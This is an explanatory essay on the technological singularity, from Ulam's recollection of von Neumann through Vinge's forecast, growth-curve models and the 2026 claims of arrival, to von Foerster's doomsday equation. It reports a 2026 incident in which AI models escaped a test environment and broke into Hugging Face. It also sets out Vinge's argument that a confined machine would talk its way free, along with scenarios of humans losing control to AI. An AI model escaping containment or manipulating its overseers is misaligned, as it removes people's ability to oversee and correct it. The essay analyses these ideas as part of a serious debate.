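# Would a technological singularity end human affairs or only speed them up?

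## What the question means

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, usually the work of machines more intelligent than people, breaks the continuity of human history. Histories of the idea tend to begin with *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that things seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

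Von Neumann grew up in Budapest, moved to Princeton in 1930 and contributed to quantum theory, game theory, the modern computer and American nuclear strategy. He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he died in February 1957, aged 53. Ulam, a Pole from Lwów, first visited America in 1935 at von Neumann's invitation. He worked on the wartime atomic bomb and later, with Edward Teller, devised the design for the hydrogen bomb.

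The record of their talk is a single sentence that Ulam wrote from memory. He gives no date for the talk and does not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". Letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged around the New Year show how the sentence reached print. Ulam sent J. Robert Oppenheimer, von Neumann's director at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a draft that he had written in haste to meet a deadline. The draft already contained the sentence exactly as published, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a thing.

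The clause "as we know them" allows Ulam's sentence to mean that human affairs may continue in a form that nobody from 1958 would recognise, and that only a way of living ends. Without the clause, the sentence would mean that human affairs stop. The surrounding pages offer some support for each reading. Just before the sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that the interests of humanity might change and that quite different things might come to occupy people's minds, which assumes that people will still exist. A page later, Ulam reports that after the Second World War von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, a forecast that proved wrong.

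The mathematical meaning of "singularity" may be a further clue to Ulam's remark, if he meant the term strictly. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so its behaviour nearby does not determine a value at the point itself. On the next page Ulam compares von Neumann's political forecasts to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot extend a function through an essential singularity. On this reading, the remark is about where forecasting fails. But this is a conjecture about Ulam's word choice, and he was in a hurry, so it should not carry much weight.

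Von Neumann's published writing is better evidence of his view. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that industry had so far absorbed its tensions by spreading over more territory, and that the Earth was now running out of room. He thought the crisis would probably grow far beyond earlier ones by 1980, and that nobody could say how it would end. He was calmer in the closing passage, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, where he wrote that people have met such tests before and seem able to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". The essay describes danger and unpredictability, and survival is its most hopeful answer. It does not discuss superhuman machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) built a forecast on von Neumann's remark, but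 conceded that von Neumann seemed to have only normal progress in mind.

### Four senses of "end", and acceleration

At least four outcomes could count as an end of human affairs.

- Extinction: every human being dies. A machine-designed disease with no survivors would be a case.
- Loss of control: people live on but can no longer change the direction of their civilisation. AI systems might run the banks, the armies and the ministries, with no election able to remove them.
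- Replacement by successors: other beings take over humanity's place, perhaps as its heirs. People might copy their minds into machines, generation after generation, until nobody chooses to have a body.
- A world people can no longer understand or predict: humans are still there, possibly in comfort, while courts, markets and laboratories run on reasoning that no living expert can follow.

Speeding up human affairs, as opposed to ending them, means that the same kinds of change happen in less time and people still take part and make decisions. For example, a vaccine that used to take ten years would take one, and a regulator would still decide whether to license it.

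Writers on the subject often mix different meanings of "technological singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term altogether. His list includes accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and a transition in which posthuman or artificial minds succeed humanity, but not extinction as such. It also includes the moment at which progress begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people understand by the word.

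The literature on AI risk is the better source on extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people stay alive and prosperous. Their definitions are usefully strict. Handing decisions to machines is not yet loss of control, because people may keep the right and the means to take those decisions back. Extinction is a stronger claim still. Human populations are scattered and some would adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and no one would survive. Evidence that AI is powerful or improving quickly does not explain this.

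They also count irreversible collapse, in which humans survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Collapse fits none of the four senses above, because in a collapse technology breaks down instead of outpacing people.

The boundary between extinction and replacement is less clear. By the Sienickis' definition, humanity is extinct once the last living *Homo sapiens* has died. If humans freely turned themselves into something else, humanity would be extinct by that definition, yet the people involved might see their successors as their own future, much as parents see their children. Whether that would be a loss depends on what one thinks people are, and measuring growth can't settle that question.

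The claim that people could not comprehend the future after a singularity can mean either that the future will be strange or that it is unknowable in principle. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares the break to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The stronger claim, that the future is unknowable in principle, is hard to reconcile with confident forecasts of acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 has assumed that the future will remain predictable. Anyone who thinks that only an equal mind can predict a superhuman one has to reject that forecast.

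#### How they come apart

People could survive and live well without control, and they could lose control slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes human influence over the economy, culture and the state eroding as AI replaces the work and judgement that gave people that influence, without any single transformative breakthrough. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that a society would let this happen without resistance. He objects that in such scenarios feedback only ever makes things worse and nobody organises in opposition. If he is right, a slow loss of control offers some protection because it gives opposition time to form. But he also thinks the mere expectation of a technological singularity could set off serious social conflict before any machine capable of causing one exists.

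Sandberg gives an even simpler example of an end without acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a fixed level X while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y = a + bt, from a starting point a far below X. The machines reach human level at time t = (X − a)/b and then pull ahead, with no change in the growth rate b. People watching may well find this sudden, because they are poor at distinguishing degrees of less-than-human ability and notice only the final approach to human level.

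The reverse is also possible in theory, since control does not by definition require slow change. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists ways people might keep control while AI helps build better AI: careful monitoring, a limit on how much capability may rise per month, and enforced pauses at set levels. Each works partly by slowing progress, which suggests that speed and control are in tension in practice, even if they are logically compatible.

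Speed therefore matters relative to the people and institutions doing the steering. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), where C(AI) stands for the AI capabilities that matter and C(control) for the combined ability of developers and governments to understand, watch and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens whenever C(AI) grows faster than C(control). They caution that this proves little, since neither quantity has an agreed scale, a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin, and a constant one may already be unsafe. Still, it shows why "only faster" is not automatically reassuring. Von Neumann raised the same worry in 1955 when he asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments quickly enough.

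He also noticed that the greater speed of the industrial revolution mostly spread human processes over larger areas, creating bigger markets, states and wars, rather than making those processes shorter. People's reactions and habits still set how long things took. Faster progress in the laboratory may therefore not speed up ordinary life.

### Three growth curves

Claims about speed usually come down to the shape of a curve, and three shapes matter.

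Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. Savings at 7 per cent interest double roughly every ten years, whether they start at ten pounds or ten million. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A finite-time singularity is the extreme case, in which doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit before a definite date. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

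In the table below, the first doubling takes two years in every row.

| Growth | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time to 10 doublings | Time to 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 20 years | 200 years |
| Super-exponential, without a singularity | 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … | 5.9 years | 10.4 years |
| Finite-time singularity | 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | a day and a half short of 4 years | still just short of 4 years |

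The bottom row comes from a toy model that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, machines do all the research that makes computers faster. When their speed doubles, so does the pace of the research, and the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. Each doubling takes half the time left until year 4, so infinitely many fit within four years.

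In the middle row the nth doubling takes 2/n years. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. The third and fourth doublings together take more than a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. There is therefore no date by which infinitely many doublings are complete.

This middle case is easy to miss because a popular formula excludes it. Economists often write the growth of a quantity A as dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant. Growth is exponential when p = 1, and when p is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity at a finite date, so all super-exponential growth in this formula ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. Under dA/dt = A log A, for instance, A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. He warns that rising growth rates do not show which kind of curve one is on. If some measure of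 AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and kept to that pattern, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

An exponential curve has no special moment, because each stretch has the same shape as the one before it, only larger. Anyone who predicts a break from exponential growth must therefore rely on something outside the curve, such as a threshold that machines cross or a resource that runs out. The point applies widely, because many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes.

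### What infinity does not tell us

Hardly anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite, but Sandberg complained that people hear "singularity", think of an infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A hundred doublings multiply a quantity by about 10³⁰, and energy, materials or the time an experiment takes will normally limit growth long before then. If an equation reaches infinity on a certain date, it is sensible to conclude that it stops describing the world before that date.

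A singularity in a growth curve does not imply that something terrible or wonderful happens to people. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted curves with a singularity to long records of population, output and share prices, and took the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. They suggested that the new regime might be a severe recession on a dying planet, or a society that values knowledge over material wealth and lives in balance with nature, and the same family of curves was compatible with both. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) explains that simple models cannot predict what the change will be because they leave out the limiting factors that would drive it.

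Sometimes the infinity results only from the choice of scale. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between mistakes, which rises as the machine improves and becomes infinite if it stops making them. On another scale, the share of tasks it gets right, the machine would only have improved from just under 100 per cent to 100 per cent. Its users would have a very reliable machine, and human affairs would go on.

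The nine cases below include forecasts, models and real events, from Vinge's 1993 forecast that the human era would end to the arrival of AI in research mathematics in 2026. For each, the question is what would end, what would only go faster, and how strong the argument and evidence are.

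## Vinge's 1993 forecast that the human era would end

In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, recalled using the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. He first published the idea in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first "fling" at the subject. He made the full argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993, saying that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

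### The argument

Vinge saw four routes to an intelligence greater than human. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident that it would happen, since only one has to work.

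The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the hardware trend. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that the hardware estimate might be badly off, since a minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed. In that case, the machines of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, even after the hardware was good enough.

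Vinge argued that once such minds drive progress, progress will be much faster and will produce still smarter minds on a shorter time scale. He compared this to the difference between animals and people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test each change on living creatures. People can test plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such tests faster still, he argued, would put us in a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

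The idea of minds building better minds came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build it in the twentieth century.

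Good's reasoning is valid, but it leaves out the size and speed of the improvements. A machine that designs better than every engineer can design a better machine, but Good's definition doesn't specify how much better, or whether the next round takes a week or thirty years. Vinge's complaint was that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

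Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent the singularity, even if every government were in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else does it first. He rejected containment too, comparing a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Strict rules built into the machine's mind would fail for the same reason as a ban, he argued, because rules tight enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competition would favour a stronger one.

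Competition certainly puts a country that stops alone at a disadvantage, but it does not follow that all countries together cannot hold back, and Vinge offers no separate argument that they cannot. In 1998, Sandberg gave the example of nuclear weapons. The United States could not stop others from developing them, but the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread. Countries therefore partly succeeded in restraining a technology with a clear military advantage.

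The argument also explains why von Neumann's "normal progress" was not enough for Vinge, who considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb, a picture he took from Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, which foresaw an end of progress. As long as people have to absorb the results, acceleration eventually stalls. In the interview with Orban, Vinge went further and said that without something smarter than humans, progress too fast for people to understand probably would not happen at all. If he is right, human affairs cannot keep accelerating under human direction, and must either pass to other minds or level off.

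### Which end he meant

Vinge's essay covers all four senses of an end, and he gives them very different weights. He says physical extinction is possible but may not be the scariest outcome. A superhuman civilisation would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, such as controlling machines or running the lower functions of larger minds. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. None need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to human beings left. This would be a form of replacement by successors that hardly anyone would choose.

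Even in Vinge's best case, humans are replaced. In the closing pages he imagines that humans become their own successors, live as long as the universe lasts and treat kindly those who prefer to stay as they were. The people who stay behind might even appear to be masters of godlike slaves, but they would have lost control without noticing. Among the immortals, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that kept growing might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it began as. Vinge also doubts that good and evil, ideas made for separate and unchanging minds, would apply to such a world.

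In all of these futures "the human era" is over, including the one in which everyone lives. Vinge evidently counts an era as human when humans are the most intelligent beings in it and their thinking drives events. By that definition, the arrival of superhuman minds would end the era almost automatically, so the abstract's alarming second sentence is little evidence of whether anyone would die.

### Whether smarter means unknowable

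Vinge also wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and he said elsewhere that things beyond the singularity were completely unknowable. This claim became the most disputed part of his forecast. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the economist Hanson tried to have the idea examined properly in 1998 by inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people enthusiastic about radical technology.

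The thirteen replies in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) contain surprisingly little doubt that superhuman minds are possible. Vinge noticed this, since most people he talked to balked at the idea of a machine even equal to a human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had run together: progress turns almost vertical, superintelligence appears, and nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Bostrom thought the third might well be false even if the other two were true, and called it a "mental block". Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since no action now could have foreseeable effects later. He thought one could predict, for example, that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and would arrange the world to suit those values.

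Hanson criticized Vinge's favourite analogy, that people will understand posthumans as little as goldfish understand people. The analogy ranks all minds on a single scale, where minds at each level cannot understand those above them. Hanson thought there was a threshold instead. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people have general language and can follow almost any idea if someone explains it in enough detail. Groups also understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to be about as hard to foresee as usual, or perhaps somewhat harder, but not impossible.

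The programmer Hal Finney, by contrast, accepted the comparison to lower animals. In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), he pointed out that a butterfly has a working model of humans as large animals to avoid. Lice, ants and cockroaches have long prospered alongside people without understanding human society. A simple mind can predict a cleverer one on the few points that matter to it. This is a good answer to the claim that cleverer minds are "unknowable", but it is less comforting than it sounds. The louse's model fails once someone invents a medicated shampoo, which the louse could not have predicted from its experience.

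Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. An election is uncertain, yet a forecaster can give the candidates very unequal odds, and Nielsen thought the same would be possible for a world with dominant machines. Physics and computer science already rule out some things. No device can copy an unknown quantum state, and no known kind of computer can solve certain problems efficiently. He admitted that such limits are little help in predicting politics or economics, which are hard to forecast even now.

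In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had only an intuition, not a "killer argument", against Hanson. He also found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person, but a vast unconscious apparatus would supply it with extraordinarily good hunches. He reduced his claim to two sentences, saying that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He added that he was not claiming a literal infinity.

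"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so an end of this kind could be mild or severe. Extinction, loss of control and replacement could happen even if people understood what was coming, just as a person may predict quite accurately that a stronger party will take their house.

Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and would find the passage smooth. On this view, people who enhance their own minds as they go would never reach a point they couldn't understand. Vinge thought this assumed they would remain the same people. He replied in the 1998 debate that a four-cell embryo also grows smoothly into a child, yet it seems odd to call the child an enhanced embryo.

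### How fast, and for whom

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that, once the unknowability claim was softened, the real dispute was about time. Almost anyone will grant that our descendants might be unimaginable after a billion years of improvement. Vinge expected that change to happen within a few years, some decades from now, and he supported this speed by analogy with evolution.

Hanson suspected that many people were imagining something simpler, an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first round takes a month. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many rounds fit into 101 months, or just under eight and a half years. But he expected the task to get harder, because engineers make the easy improvements first. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades, but Moore's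 law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up because the designs had also become harder. In later models of AI research, the outcome depends on whether capability or difficulty rises faster.

Hanson also objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become vastly faster without much effect on economic growth. Finney answered that computers in 1998 still added too little to humanity's total brainpower to show up, and that this would change once they dominated the total. Hanson conceded that this might be so, but calculated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. Economists would find that astonishing, but it is still far slower than a transformation in a month.

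Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, raise money and work with slower people and firms. He also doubted that a machine with human-level intelligence would immediately increase its own, since human researchers have the same level and have not managed to increase theirs. The change might take years, decades or centuries. On More's view, people would remain involved because the superintelligences would need them, at least for a good while, and human affairs would speed up without breaking off.

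Others doubted that a break, if it came, would involve everyone. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought a small group might pass beyond the view of the rest of humanity, most of whom would barely notice. Nielsen questioned whether clever machines would want to run human life, comparing the situation to that of people and bacteria, which can both claim to dominate the Earth because they mostly want different things from it. Vinge liked the comparison and accepted that superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, but he feared that second- and third-rate ones might stay behind in our space.

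Damien Sullivan argued on the email list that the singularity had already happened. No single person understands a whole Boeing 747, and companies, held together by money, law and writing, already make things too complex for any one mind. If human minds one day dissolved into a pool of linked thinking abilities, a novelist would call it the end of humanity, while an economist might record a modest rise in national income. The end he describes involves hardly any acceleration, whereas Vinge had tied the two together.

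Hanson eventually gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions on timing. That is a little harsh, because Vinge had offered reasons, but they were all analogies. He was still arguing by analogy ten years later, in the interview with Orban. He said that a "hard take-off" of about a hundred hours was frightening but not implausible, and that most of his friends who discussed the subject disagreed. One of his examples was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world within about twenty minutes. The worm shows how quickly a finished program can spread over a network, but it did not have to invent anything, which Hanson and More considered the slow part.

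### If the singularity does not come

In the 1998 debate, Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on. He put a very fast take-off first and, second, a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. In February 2007 he devoted an evening talk to this second possibility at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the very long term. His notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), first compare our grasp of events after a singularity to a flatworm's grasp of opera, then discuss how the forecast could go wrong.

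In the scenario Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ever larger software projects collapse, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster machines that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, although physics would have allowed it to continue. Strong AI and the technologies that depend on it never arrive. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in care homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was.

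He sketched three futures after that. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to the Cold War's nuclear stand-off of mutually assured destruction, and a war ends civilisation in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around 3 billion and a tolerant, educated civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. "The Wheel of Time" is a long series of catastrophes and recoveries. According to the foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), Vinge thought the Wheel of Time the most probable of the three, and he urged building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as insurance.

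In the talk, Vinge said he still regarded the singularity he had forecast in 1993 as the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future. So he saw the end of the human era as one of the better things that could happen, and thought that without it there was a fair chance of people dying in large numbers. He also doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup whose minds work without a massive network. When asked how long the dangerous period would last, when AIs were clever enough to destroy us but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said "about four hours."

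### His signs, checked in 2026

Vinge said in advance what people should see if he was right and if he was wrong, so they can check his forecast before the period it covers ends.

Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could no longer cope with the complexity. He presented this scenario again in 2005, alongside the singularity, in *Talk for USENIX'05*. The clock speeds of single processors did stall in the middle of that decade, though mainly because of heat. Manufacturers then set many processors to work in parallel, as in the hardware that runs today's AI, and total computing power kept growing. Sandberg had outlined this workaround in his 1998 comment.

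Vinge's best prediction concerned software. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against the singularity if programming remained deterministic engineering, but that it was probably coming if the most powerful systems were built by unpredictable, biological methods. He thought people might be describing those systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, came to dominate AI research in the early 2010s.

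Vinge also expected automation to climb to higher and higher jobs. Software engineering is skilled and well paid, and according to the newsletter Telling the Future, Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of the AI company's new code in May 2026. Vinge's stricter test was true technological unemployment, which he described in 1998 as lasting and as more than jobs moving to new sectors. One company's share of machine-written code cannot establish that, because the programmers may be checking code or deciding what to build, and it takes years to find out whether lost jobs come back elsewhere.

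Vinge expected ideas to spread faster, until even radical ones soon became commonplace. In 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, down from decades, but joked that his imagination might be failing with age. He gave no way of measuring the delay. His own idea of the singularity fits this claim poorly, since it went into print in 1983 and took some four decades to become a routine subject of business news.

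Vinge wrote that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* puts that incident, and a similar one at Anthropic, next to Vinge's sentence about surprise. It also quotes Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, who blamed incompetence, saying the test environment was not properly sealed. The breakout supports Vinge's view that confinement tends to fail in practice. However, his argument relied on a mind fast enough to outwit careful jailers, whereas these models got out through a flaw in the test environment.

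The evidence on whether a singularity can be prevented is mixed. That autumn Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI seconded him, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. Vinge did not foresee competitors agreeing publicly that they should slow down. It is still uncertain whether they will do so while each watches the others, and Vinge doubted that they would.

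Vinge was wrong about the easiest route to superhumanity. In 1993 he thought it very likely that joining people to computers would be easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, but so far pure AI has progressed faster. His proposals for the human route included chess teams of people and computers.

### Announcements that it has arrived

Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. In February, Elon Musk described a social network where AI agents talk to one another as its beginning (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". On a podcast on 25 July, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*,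 quote him as adding that it would be "hugely positive".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of them had defined the term. Press definitions also differed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, while Live Science defines it as a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict where the technology will go. Neither definition requires the human era to end. Altman plainly does not expect it to, and he uses the term to describe acceleration, which is not what Vinge meant by it.

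Musk made the most categorical statement on 22 November, when he wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old does untaught, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training,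 and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

Vinge's 2007 definition requires creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, so one proof is far from enough. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) also notes that Musk neither named a model nor gave specific evidence. LeCun's examples have a weakness too, because Good's argument depends on a single skill, the design of better machines. A system that could do that unaided would start the feedback whether or not it could drive. Neither a proof in number theory nor a clumsy robot shows whether a system has that skill.

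In The Week's 2026 article *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself. But he thinks today's systems can't keep learning from their work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also warns that people might not notice when the singularity arrives, just as someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the point of no return while everything around them looks the same as before.

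## The 1960 equation that set a doomsday for 13 November 2026

Vinge gave his forecast a window of twenty-five years, but Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) had named a day in the title of their *Science* article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". A line beneath the title stated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, so readers can compare the whole forecast with what happened.

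Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He and his two co-authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and none of them was a demographer. The doomsday date would have been his 115th birthday. He had once been a stage magician, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people but wanted to show, in a way people would notice, that a population growing at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble.

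### Why more people might mean faster growth

People who study animal populations often start from the equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of animals and a is the growth rate per animal, births minus deaths. If a stays the same, the population grows exponentially. Usually a falls as N rises, because more animals compete for the same food, and the population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

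Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might reverse this because they can talk to one another and form coalitions. A humanity that cooperated fully would be like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would be a stronger player, with better living conditions, so a would rise with N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants found from the data. The solution has the form N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, so the population becomes infinite at t₀.

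They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differ from this curve by about 7 per cent on average. Since k is almost exactly 1, the percentage growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, and twice as many people grow at twice the rate. That is enough for a finite-time singularity. The reason takes two lines:

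- For N to double, (2026.87 − t)^0.99 must halve, so the time left must shrink to about half.
- Each doubling therefore takes about half the time left, and the doubling time reaches zero on the date itself.

Counting from 1960, the curve doubles by late 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018.

The equation's date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Naming an exact day was a joke, though the year was meant seriously.

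The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The fit is much better evidence of a stable pattern in recent centuries than in the first millennium, because nobody counted the world's people in Charlemagne's day and the early figures are reconstructions. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, finds the agreement extraordinary for a shorter period, from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

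The authors also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age astronomers gave the universe in 1960. They explained that the equation assumes people who communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning that far back. So they knew that their relation between population size and growth held only under certain conditions, but they did not ask whether those conditions might also fail in the future.

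### Squeezed, not starved

The article describes extinction by crowding. Most people who worried about population in 1960 followed the English economist Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept food production in pace with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." Their forecast about food was more accurate than that of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following two decades.

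They did not think the squeeze was inevitable. They argued that because people now shape their own surroundings, they can also control their own numbers. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and thought that finding a way to hold the number steady mattered more than choosing the number. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed some current proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and expected any such mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

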